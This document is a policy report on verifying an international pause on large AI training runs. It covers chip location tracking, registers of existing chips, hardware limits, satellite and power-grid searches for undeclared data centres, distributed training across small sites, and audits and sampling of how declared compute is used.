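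Delays in network equipment make the estimate less precise. The Center for AI Safety, an advocacy and research group that supports location checks, puts the accuracy at about 50 miles. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts it at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). If the calculation uses the speed of light, a single server can confirm that a chip is within 20 miles only if the reply arrives within about 0.2 milliseconds, so the server has to be close by. According to research cited in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

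Timing this precise can show that a chip has left the country, which is what export officials want to know. A moratorium regulator also has to notice when a chip moves from a declared site to a hidden one across town, and timing alone would often miss that. A chip's location also doesn't show who is using it, since a customer on another continent can rent it over the internet.

The scheme also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracts a chip's key can put it into another device near the landmark server, and that device can then answer in the chip's place. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose instead to recognise each chip by small physical differences in its hardware. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small tests, and a state trying to cheat would put much more effort into defeating it.

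A chip may also stop responding. The owner may have disconnected it for maintenance, or a smuggler may have taken it. The regulator knows which chip to look for but not where it is, so an inspector still has to visit its last known site.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's tracking tool

American lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to stop the smuggling of AI chips to China. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed it in March 2026 and called its requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, later said that Nvidia's staff had privately told him the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia never put this in writing, but James Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer,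 told AI Frontiers that adding chip tracking would take little work because the chips already have communication hardware and would need only a firmware update.

The Act is close to becoming law as part of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. On 3 December 2026, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add the Act to the bill (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text on 8 December, and it includes language from the Act (Hindustan Times, *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions*, 2026). The bill still needed final votes and the president's signature at that point.

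The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported AI chips. The department could choose among several mechanisms, including timed signals, company attestations and periodic on-site audits. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move chips before the auditors arrive. The objection is sound, but the department could address it by making audits unannounced.

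For a moratorium, the larger weakness is that the March text covers only chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them. It would not cover the chips in American data centres, on which several leading developers train their models.

Nvidia has deployed a tool, Fleet Intelligence, that helps customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. It uses server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use the tool, but it gave no starting date. The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if each had the power of three H100s, together they would provide about 2% of the world's AI computing power at the start of 2026.

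Older chips may be hard to add. According to Voltgrid News, Nvidia says the signed self-reports behind the tool work only on its two newest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. But Transformer reports that engineers have demonstrated location checks on the older H100, so the limit may come more from Nvidia's product than from the hardware.

### Chips sold before the register begins

A new register can be used to track each chip from the factory, but developers already own enough chips for many forbidden training runs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimated on 8 January 2026 that the world's stock was more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, these chips would draw over 10 gigawatts of power, roughly twice as much as New York City uses.

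Epoch AI estimates that the stock tripled in 2025. Another tripling would bring it to about 45 million by the end of 2026. In the third quarter of 2026, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, according to Epoch AI.

These are estimates of sales, not counts of chips in buildings. They cover Nvidia from 2022, Google from 2023, and Amazon, AMD and Huawei from 2024. Epoch AI thinks this captures the large majority of the world's AI compute, which is good enough for most research. But for a regulator, even a 5% undercount of 15 million H100-equivalents would leave 750,000 unaccounted for, enough to perform 10^25 operations in about nine hours.

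A regulator could start with the sellers' past sales records and ask each buyer to account for its purchases. Large cloud companies have invoices, insurance and tax records that make a false declaration risky. Small buyers are harder to trace, especially after a resale or bankruptcy. The regulator could let owners declare chips without punishment until a deadline, and manufacturers could refuse repairs and software updates for any chip missing from the register.

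Rapid growth in the number of chips would help a register that began well before a moratorium. If the stock tripled every year and every new chip were registered, older chips would make up only a third of the total after one year and a ninth after two. A moratorium would probably slow sales, so the older share would fall more slowly if the register began at the same time. The regulator might then have to wait until the 2030s for most of the undeclared chips to wear out, since chips last three to six years.

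Smuggled chips are the part of the old stock least likely to appear in honest declarations. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged in the Senate on 3 December 2026 that smugglers bring computers with his company's chips into China. Nobody has an exact count, but criminal cases give some idea of the scale. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people with illegally sending servers and AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state news outlet. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, that sum would buy 80,000 of them, enough to perform 10^25 operations in less than four days. The conversion is rough, and the accusation is unproven and covers only one alleged scheme.

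Under an international moratorium, China could complete its declaration only by listing chips that its companies obtained in breach of American law, and each serial number would help prosecutors identify the seller. The two governments might have to agree not to prosecute anyone on the basis of the register. Such an agreement would be unpopular in Washington, but without it Chinese owners would have a strong reason to leave those chips out. Rewards for people who report smuggled chips could recover some of the missing information.

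### Building the limit into the chip

A register of papers and counts can show that a chip has disappeared, but the chip keeps working wherever it goes. Al Ramiah and colleagues want to change this with a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls that would make a forbidden training run technically difficult as well as illegal. Their plan includes a global register, a chain of custody, customer checks and export controls, but it adds several limits inside the hardware:

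- a cap on the number of operations a chip may perform
- offline licensing, under which a chip needs a valid licence to keep running and can check it without an internet connection
- fixed sets, which let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a chosen group of others
- model locking, which restricts the models that the hardware can run

Al Ramiah and colleagues compare such controls to payroll tax, which an employer withholds before paying the worker. An inspection resembles a tax audit, which finds unpaid tax afterwards. With offline licensing, a stolen chip would stop working when its licence ran out, even if the regulator had not found it. A thief could keep it running only by breaking its security or obtaining a false licence.

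A cap on each chip's operations is less useful by itself. If 10,000 H100s share a month-long training run of 10^25 operations, each performs 10^21. A chip serving permitted customers performs as many in the same time. A cap low enough to stop the training run would therefore shut down ordinary services too, unless someone checked what each chip was doing and renewed its allowance.

The main obstacle is time. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that some of their mechanisms are not ready for use, particularly those that need hardware changes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* gives a more hopeful timeline for one device, a secure processor attached to existing chips, which engineers could perhaps design and test in under two years. They would still have to fit it to millions of those chips, and owners would first have to declare them for a register.

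Politics may also be an obstacle. Nvidia has said it wants no "kill switches" in its chips, and foreign buyers would worry about who could refuse to renew a licence. A flaw in the licensing system could also stop computers in hospitals and banks along with a forbidden training run. The Chip Security Act avoids this dispute. According to the Center for AI Safety, its text must not be read as requiring a kill switch or a mechanism that disables a chip outside a permitted area. Congress would therefore need to pass a separate law for the Pause Button, even if every exported chip already reported its location.

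## Finding data centres that were not declared

A data centre running unregistered chips still draws electricity, gives off heat and needs staff, and a regulator or a foreign intelligence service can look for those signs from outside. A site with 100,000 chips is very hard to overlook, but a site with 100 chips is harder to find because it fits in a shipping container.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten try to find the size at which the search for undeclared data centres stops working. They start from the principle that any collection of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under control. The regulator must therefore keep declared sites within the rules, make sure every new chip goes to a declared site, and find existing chips that nobody declared.

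The eight proposals are the four plans with numerical limits and four studies of verification: *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance*, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Seven of the eight would put inspectors in declared data centres. Six would use satellites to look for undeclared ones, five would monitor electricity use and five would protect whistleblowers. *Keep the Future Human* and the Pause Button plan include no method of finding undeclared data centres.

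Koopmanschap and Barten expect that it will remain feasible to control declared sites and new chips even if dangerous models come to need much less compute. In the worst case, the regulator can cut the power to a declared site, and governments can halt production at the few factories that make advanced chips. Neither step helps against a site nobody has found, so the agreement is limited by how small a site a search can find.

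### What satellites can see

Large data centres are easiest to spot during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes how builders clear the land, lay foundations, raise a steel frame, close the roof, and then install cooling and electrical equipment. Free satellite images with a resolution of ten metres can show the clearing, but recognising the equipment requires a resolution of about 50 centimetres. Analysts can also use such images to check companies' claims. In April 2025, the developer Khazna reported that the steel structures of its 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed that part of the building still had no foundations.

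At a finished site, analysts look for a combination of cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A warehouse may be just as large and flat, but it has loading bays and little cooling. Epoch AI uses the number and size of the cooling units to estimate a site's IT power, the electricity its computing equipment can use. It expects about 80% of these estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure.

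Epoch AI usually finds data centres by following leads. Its researchers read that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, so they searched images of the county for freshly cleared land and compared the buildings there with an Amazon site in Indiana. The search is much harder without a lead, and the Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to it because data centres can look generic. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30% to 79%. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing. This coverage is modest given that most owners weren't hiding their sites, though a government would have more images, more analysts and the power to demand records.

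Factories and ordinary data centres are the buildings most likely to be mistaken for AI data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other data centres. Aircraft and drones take sharper pictures from more angles, but they also see only the outside of a building, and a state can bar them from its airspace.

### Heat and electricity

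Data centres that run and cool their chips around the clock may stay within a narrow range of temperatures all day, which a thermal camera could detect. HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, takes thermal images with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects images at that resolution to show useful details of data centres but leaves testing this to future research, so the smallest site the method can reveal is unknown. A factory that runs day and night could be mistaken for a data centre.

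An undeclared data centre may be detectable through its electricity supply. According to *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026), a typical American distribution line, which carries power from a substation to a neighbourhood, supplies roughly 6 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site would normally need a special connection, which the utility would have to know about. Generating power on site avoids the utility but can leave other traces. In 2025, aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus data centre in Memphis showed 35 gas turbines, although its permits covered only 15.

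The utility's records also include many innocent customers with large, steady demand. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which is probably an undercount. Smelters, paper mills, chip factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines can look similar in the records. The United States has at least 137 such mines. Investigators could still work through a list of that length. Smaller sites would be harder to find this way, because a load of 100 kilowatts, or about 100 H100s, is no larger than that of many mid-size businesses, and the United States has millions of them.

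Parshall is more hopeful about small sites because their pattern of power use can stand out even when the amount does not. Sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households, but about 943,000 commercial buildings in the United States average more than 25 kilowatts. A typical business's average power use is about half its peak, while a site that trains a model runs close to its peak day and night. In a sample of 796 buildings that averaged at least 50 kilowatts, only six used power nearly as steadily as a training site. If the same share held for all 943,000, inspectors would have about 7,000 buildings to check.

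Utilities already look for hidden electricity use. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering parts of its network with the readings from meters downstream, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This comparison detects only stolen power, so it would miss a secret data centre that pays its bills. The data centre's constant power use might still reveal it, unless it shares a meter with a much larger business.

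Power records can raise legal problems too. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of customers who used unusually large amounts of electricity, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued over the practice. An international agreement faces a more basic difficulty, because the records belong to utilities in the country under suspicion. With access to a site's meter, inspectors could also look for the regular cycle in power use that a training run produces, although *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) finds that other loads with a similar cycle set off the same alarm.

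### Purchases, staff and intelligence

Customs data and sales records may show who has bought chips, cooling equipment, transformers and generators. In the United States, diesel generators normally require an air quality permit, and the application often lists their number and power. Cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 megawatts, so an order for them suggests a large site. A smaller data centre can use the same air conditioners as a supermarket. Hospitals also buy generators and chillers, so these records are more useful for checking sites already under suspicion than for finding new ones.

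Large training runs need people nearby to make repairs. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). At that rate, a run on 10,000 chips would stop about every five hours. Some repairs involve unplugging parts or cleaning cables by hand, so a site of this size would probably need technicians at all hours. The MIRI draft and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* also propose monitoring where AI researchers work. A group of specialists who disappear from public view may have joined a secret project, but they may also have retired or started a company. Small sites are harder to detect through their staff because they employ few people.

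Intelligence agencies can combine these clues with informants and intercepted communications. Scher and colleagues think agencies can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and could find large ones within days or weeks. Public evidence for this is thin, since agencies don't publish what they can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten expect intercepted internet traffic to help little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Sensors that pick up vibration, noise or electromagnetic signals have to be close by, so they can be used to check a suspected site but not to search a whole country. They may be most useful for underground sites, which satellites cannot image.

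Several detection methods can fail at once when a data centre is in an unusual location. Teague and colleagues studied data centres on the seabed and found that even a site with 100,000 H100s, drawing about 150 megawatts, would usually warm the sea surface too little for satellites to detect. Its construction would be easier to detect, because only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can lay the power cables such a site needs. Teague and colleagues consider a site underground or inside an ordinary industrial building more likely, because repairs at sea would be so difficult.

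### The estimate of 10,000 chips

Koopmanschap and Barten's best-known result is that a search can find most data centres with at least about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody deliberately hides them. In a summary for a general audience, *Is a pause enforceable?*, they conclude that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more chips than that.

The number comes mainly from a test by Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s, at about one kilowatt per chip. Cooling may explain the result. A 10-megawatt data centre fits on about 2,000 square metres, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside such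 a small building looks unusual. Smaller sites use more common equipment, as the comparison below shows. Its training times assume that chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Where else it is found | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | mostly on much larger buildings | 3 days | 29 days |
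| 1,000 | 1 MW | air-cooled chillers | hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | packaged air conditioners | 43% of US commercial buildings | 290 days | 8 years |

The evidence for an exact limit is weak. The largest site that Clymer's program missed had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts, and the sample contained no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the method's true limit could be well below 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, Epoch AI notes that Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside and can still hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium AI chips. A search based on cooling could miss such a building even if nobody had tried to disguise it.

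Deliberate concealment weakens the estimate further. Koopmanschap and Barten write that nobody can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites near the upper end would be hard to hide. Chip records put only a loose upper bound on hidden capacity. When they wrote, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for.

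Few industrial plants use enough electricity to mask the demand of a large secret data centre. Parshall estimates that 20,000 H100s would draw about 32 megawatts, and that this would be less than a fifth of demand at only about fifty industrial sites in the United States. Inspectors could visit all of them. Parshall does not consider sites with their own power supply and no grid connection.

### What a developer could do below the limit

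A detection limit of 10,000 chips does little to help enforce the thresholds now proposed. At 40% of peak speed, 10,000 H100s would pass the MIRI draft's threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about 3 days and the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's 10^25 in about 29. They would take 290 days to reach 10^26 and about eight years to reach 10^27, the highest proposed threshold. In a year, a developer could reach 10^24 with about 80 chips and 10^25 with about 800, far fewer than satellites can be expected to reveal.

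A hidden site can do more computation if its owner is willing to wait longer. But a very long run makes little sense while technology improves quickly, because a rival who starts later with better chips and algorithms will finish first. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that the longest worthwhile run at today's pace of progress is about four and a half months, in which 10,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10^25 operations. Under a treaty that slowed progress in chips and algorithms, the same calculation gives about two years and 2.5 × 10^26 operations. A successful moratorium would therefore give smaller secret sites time to do the same amount of computation, so the regulator would have to look for smaller sites.

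Such a project would use far less power than the largest data centres. A server with eight H100s has a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts, or about 1.28 per chip. Ten thousand chips would need 12.8 megawatts, or about 14.5 with the 14% that Epoch AI adds for other computing equipment. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that Colossus 2, xAI's newer site and then the largest operating AI data centre, had 946 megawatts of IT power, about 65 times as much. Some newer chips need only about 0.66 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so the same computing capacity would require less power. The satellite limit of 10 megawatts would then correspond to about 15,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000.

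A secret training run just above a legal threshold might not produce a dangerous model, because a low limit such as the one in the MIRI draft includes a safety margin. A search that reliably finds large sites could still stop a developer from secretly training far beyond today's leading models. But the safety margin shrinks as algorithms improve, and remote detection would not show when it had disappeared.

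### Training spread over many small sites

A developer might also divide a training run among sites that are each too small to notice. Ordinary training needs the fast connections of a single cluster, but in a newer family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites combine their changes and continue. The sites exchange much less data this way, so ordinary internet connections can be enough.

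Rahman, who works at MIRI, simulated such runs using sites no larger than the 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored. By this estimate, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take two sites and $1.6 million of hardware, 10^25 would take 34 sites and $31 million, and 10^26 would take about 4,700 sites and $3.8 billion. The model also gets worse as the same amount of computation is spread over more sites. The simulated run of 10^26 FLOP produces a model only about as good as one an ordinary data centre could train with 2 × 10^25.

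The larger figures are uncertain. The biggest published run of this kind, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about half the MIRI limit, and most of the experiments behind the simulation used at most 16 copies of a model. Parshall modified the simulator, assumed much faster connections, and found that 124 to 298 sites would be enough for 10^26 FLOP. Both studies suggest that splitting a run makes the lower thresholds easy to evade, but that secretly matching the largest current runs would still be a big undertaking.

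Splitting a run also gives inspectors more places to find. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American businesses and other premises use enough electricity to mask a 16-chip site. If a developer uses *k* of them and inspectors visit *n* at random, the chance that they miss every one is roughly:

(1 − n / 235,000)^k

For a 95% chance of finding at least one site, the chance of missing every site has to fall to 5%. The figures below assume that the visits are spread over two years. Parshall's results start at 10^25, and the first row comes from applying the same formula to Rahman's two sites.

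| Size of run | 16-chip sites | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | about 91,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 13–15 | 21,000–24,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 124–298 | 1,200–2,800 |

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration carries out about 30,000 workplace inspections a year. A programme of that size could catch the larger runs but would struggle to find those at the MIRI threshold. These figures hold only if an inspector always recognises the chips on arrival, and Parshall's worst case raises the number for 10^25 to about 40,000. Two years may also be too slow, because a small run could be over before anyone found it.

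Rahman doubts that limiting internet speeds or monitoring internet traffic would help, since developers can easily get around both. Tracking chips would work better, because a training run split across sites is less efficient and needs more chips in total. Rahman also suggests that owners register clusters based on memory as well as computing speed, because the memory at each site limits the size of the model it can train.

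More sites also mean more people who might reveal them. Parshall expects each 16-chip site to need a technician's visit about once a year, so 130 sites would occupy at least one or two people full time. Electricians, internet providers and building staff might also notice an unusual installation, even if nobody had told them its purpose.

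## Checking what declared chips are used for

A register shows where the declared chips are, and a search for hidden sites may reveal some of the rest. Neither shows whether a declared site is running permitted services, a forbidden training run or both.

Workload verification means checking what a declared site's chips have computed. The simplest method is to make sure they compute nothing, which inspectors could do now. Methods that let the chips keep running depend on the owner's records or equipment that engineers have not finished building.

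### Switching chips off

To verify a shutdown, inspectors could put numbered seals on the server cabinets and a meter on the power supply. If the owner of 10,000 H100s secretly kept 100 of them on, those chips would draw about 130 kilowatts through a supply that should carry little more than the power for lighting. Inspectors would have to check the chips' identities before sealing the cabinets, since an owner could otherwise leave broken chips inside and move the working ones elsewhere.

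Checking that chips are idle requires no access to code or data, but keeping them idle is expensive. At a rent of $2 per chip per hour, the owner of 100,000 idle H100s gives up about $1.75 billion a year.

*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the technical tools are not ready. Better tools would let the data centres restart.

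A few services could continue under joint supervision. *Notes on software based compute usage verification* examines whether cryptography can prove that chips run only a permitted model. It also suggests a simpler solution for a limited number of chips, in which the United States and China would run one fixed model on them in a jointly staffed data centre. Each side could watch the other, but both would have to accept foreign staff near the machines that handle their users' data.

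### Auditing how developers divide their compute

A regulator that wants to leave most data centres running can ask developers to report how they use their chips and have auditors check the reports. Lifland proposed this for the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants developers to slow down, in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (November 2026). Companies would regularly report how much compute goes to AI research, safety research and outside customers, and third-party auditors would verify the figures, ideally with government support.

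*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes a procedure for checking what declared chips are used for. A company would log every job's chip-hours, chip type, time and user. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the datasets, and links to any other jobs or AI agents that the job started. For inference, it would record which model ran, how much text it processed and whether the results were used in training.

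Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into categories, convert the different chips into one unit and add the time that chips stood idle. Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the result every two weeks. Their illustration compares a company that spends most of its compute on making models more capable with one that has moved much of that compute to other uses:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
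|---|---|---|
| Research that makes models more capable | 64% | 19% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Customer traffic that feeds back into training | 2% | 1% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Work that improves both safety and capability counts as capability research, so a company cannot reclassify a project by pointing to its safety benefits. Dean and Larsen admit that they cannot draw a crisp line and that many cases will be hard to classify. In the parallel post *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion" (AI rapidly improving itself) by a year. They think a year is probably too little to prevent a catastrophe and would use it to set up stricter rules.

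According to Lifland, the auditors have to verify that:

- the compute they can see follows the claimed allocation
- the company uses no hidden compute outside their view

For the allocation test, auditors can examine a random sample of jobs. Dean and Larsen would have each disclosure describe, for example, 30 projects from outside capability research, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. If *f* is the share of compute in violation and *n* is the number of samples, the chance of drawing at least one violation is:

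detection probability = 1 − (1 − f)^n

If the company has mislabelled 10% of this compute, 30 samples have a 96% chance of including a mislabelled project. If it has mislabelled 1%, the chance is only 26%. The auditor also has to recognise that the project is mislabelled, which may be difficult when the company wrote the description.

To test for hidden compute, auditors need an independent figure for the company's total, so they could compare its logs with its purchase contracts, cloud bills and electricity use. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, complain that Anthropic's application to sell shares to the public did not yet include its contracts to buy computing power from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They want the contracts disclosed for investors, but a compute auditor would need the same documents.

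Even complete contracts could miss work a developer does on someone else's chips. For instance, a company under a research cap could use a rival's publicly available model to write code for its own experiments. It could also offer a model to outside customers who do AI research and pass the results back. Dean and Larsen worry most about such outside compute and about misclassified research, because both can happen without anyone lying outright. They want each disclosure to state explicitly that the company does neither.

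These audits need no new hardware, so developers could begin soon. However, Dean and Larsen think their baseline method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, which would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6% even then, but nobody has tested this figure.

If the 6% error in an allocation audit is a share of the developer's total compute, it matters much more for some rules than for others. Under a rule that caps research at 15% of compute, a developer could use up to 21% without being detected. Under a ban on training above 10^25 FLOP, a developer with a million H100s could hide the work of 60,000 of them, which would pass the threshold in about five days. Allocation audits are therefore better suited to enforcing a percentage cap than a strict limit on the size of a training run.

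Dean and Larsen would first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks that large developers publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, then move them into financial reports or another channel where a false report carries real liability. An executive who has to sign the figures might look harder for errors and for staff who conceal work from the company's leaders.

### Why a limit on training runs may not be enough

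Lifland argues that a rule should slow research as well as delay training runs. If only the runs stop, researchers keep finding better algorithms, and the unused improvements accumulate as a "software overhang". If large runs stopped for two years while algorithms became three times as efficient each year, the first run after the pause would get about nine times as much out of each operation as the last run before it. Capability could jump when runs resumed, or another country could steal the improvements and use them during the pause.

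The estimate of a ninefold jump is probably too high, because a pause on large runs would also slow algorithmic progress. But smaller experiments would continue under most of the proposed thresholds, so a moratorium meant to do more than postpone the next jump would need some control over research compute. Allocation audits are one way to check compliance.

Lifland also thinks that nearly every rule milder than a shutdown needs these audits, including rules that do not mention compute. For example, a company might have to wait several months before its own staff could use a new model. To verify the delay, auditors would have to know that none of the company's internal chips was running that model. Auditors would also need to see all of the chips if a company had to monitor its AI agents, because it could turn off the monitoring on any chips they did not see.

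### The auditors due by 31 December 2026

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on 29 September. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each company must form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models and hire an external auditor to do the same. The White House has given them until 31 December 2026 to hire the auditors, with no penalty for missing the date. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) adds that standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January.

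In these accounts the auditors monitor the safety of models, and neither account mentions compute. An auditor can test a finished model thoroughly without learning how many chips trained it or what the company's other chips were used for. Unless the January standards require auditors to check how chips are used, the audits will provide little evidence of whether companies are complying with a compute threshold. Each company also hires its own auditor, who may hesitate to report something that would lose them the contract. The audits could still give companies and auditors some practice in working together.

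In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei asked AI companies to accept embedded third-party evaluators, according to McKay (2026) in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls for Pause in AI Development, Sort Of*. An evaluator who works inside a company for months can follow a project as it changes and ask the engineers about it. To check compliance with a moratorium, the evaluator would also need access to the compute logs.

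### Recomputing a sample of the work

Developers write their own logs, and a dishonest one could record a forbidden training run as customer service. A stronger check compares the log with the computation itself. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, described an early scheme for doing this with large training runs:

1. Software built into each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
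2. The developer keeps a record of each training run, including the code, the data, the settings and copies of the model from regular points in the run.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random and retrieve their snapshots.
4. The developer shows which recorded run each snapshot came from.
5. A verifier takes one saved copy of the model, repeats the training up to the next copy and compares the two results.

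A snapshot that matches no record suggests undeclared training. If rerunning part of the training gives a different result, the record may be false. If the records pass these checks, the verifier can use them to calculate how many operations each run took. Shavit also relied on chip tracking, since a developer could avoid all these steps by training on chips inspectors did not know about.

Repeating a computation exactly is hard. Computers round decimal numbers, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different sum, and thousands of chips working together don't always add in the same order. To get identical results, engineers would have to control every part of the software, from the mathematical libraries to the system that supplies the data, and check it again after each update. They have done this for inference with a single model, but doing it for all the work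 in a large data centre would slow many ordinary jobs.

A verifier could accept small differences instead, but a cheat might hide changes within the permitted margin. Baker and colleagues also list as an open problem how to detect code and data designed to pass a partial re-run while doing something else.

### Accounting for every chip-hour

Recomputation shows that some of the declared jobs took place as described. The regulator also needs to know that the chips had no time for anything else. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this "compute accounting". A data centre keeps a register of what its chips do, a verifier checks the register, and the owner must then show that too few chip-hours remain for a violation.

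Ten thousand H100s provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours at 40% of peak speed, so the owner has to account for more than 90% of the total to rule one out. Over a year, the same run takes less than 1% of the total, so the owner has to account for more than 99%. The regulator can therefore tolerate a smaller percentage error at larger sites and over longer periods.

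An owner could also create spare chip time by overstating how long declared jobs take. Suppose a developer declares that a job kept 10,000 H100s busy for a month at 30% of peak speed, when good software would have reached 40%. The job needed only three quarters of the declared time, which leaves the equivalent of 2,500 chips free for the month. Those chips could perform 10^24 operations in about 12 days at 40% of peak speed. Baker and colleagues therefore want better methods of predicting how efficiently a given job should run and how much power it should draw.

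### How many samples are enough

The sampling formula also applies to chips. If 1% of the chips at a site are in violation, about 300 random samples give a 95% chance of catching at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.95

If a violation involves a small fraction *f* of the chips, a 95% chance of detecting it requires roughly 3/*f* samples. A violation on 0.1% of the chips would take about 3,000 samples.

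A cheater might move a forbidden run from chip to chip, so it makes sense to sample chip-hours over a longer period. The figures below show how many random chip-hours a verifier would have to check for a 95% chance of catching one forbidden run in 90 days, assuming all the chips are H100s and the run achieves 40% of peak speed.

| Declared H100s | Share of time for 10^24 FLOP | Samples | Share of time for 10^25 FLOP | Samples |
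|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.2% | 92 | 32% | 8 |
| 100,000 | 0.32% | 930 | 3.2% | 92 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032% | 9,300 | 0.32% | 930 |

Even 9,300 chip-hours would cost less than $20,000 to rent. The true cost would be higher, because each chip in a large job does a small part of the calculation and the verifier would need the data that chip received from the others. Still, the price of computing is unlikely to stop a regulator from taking enough samples.

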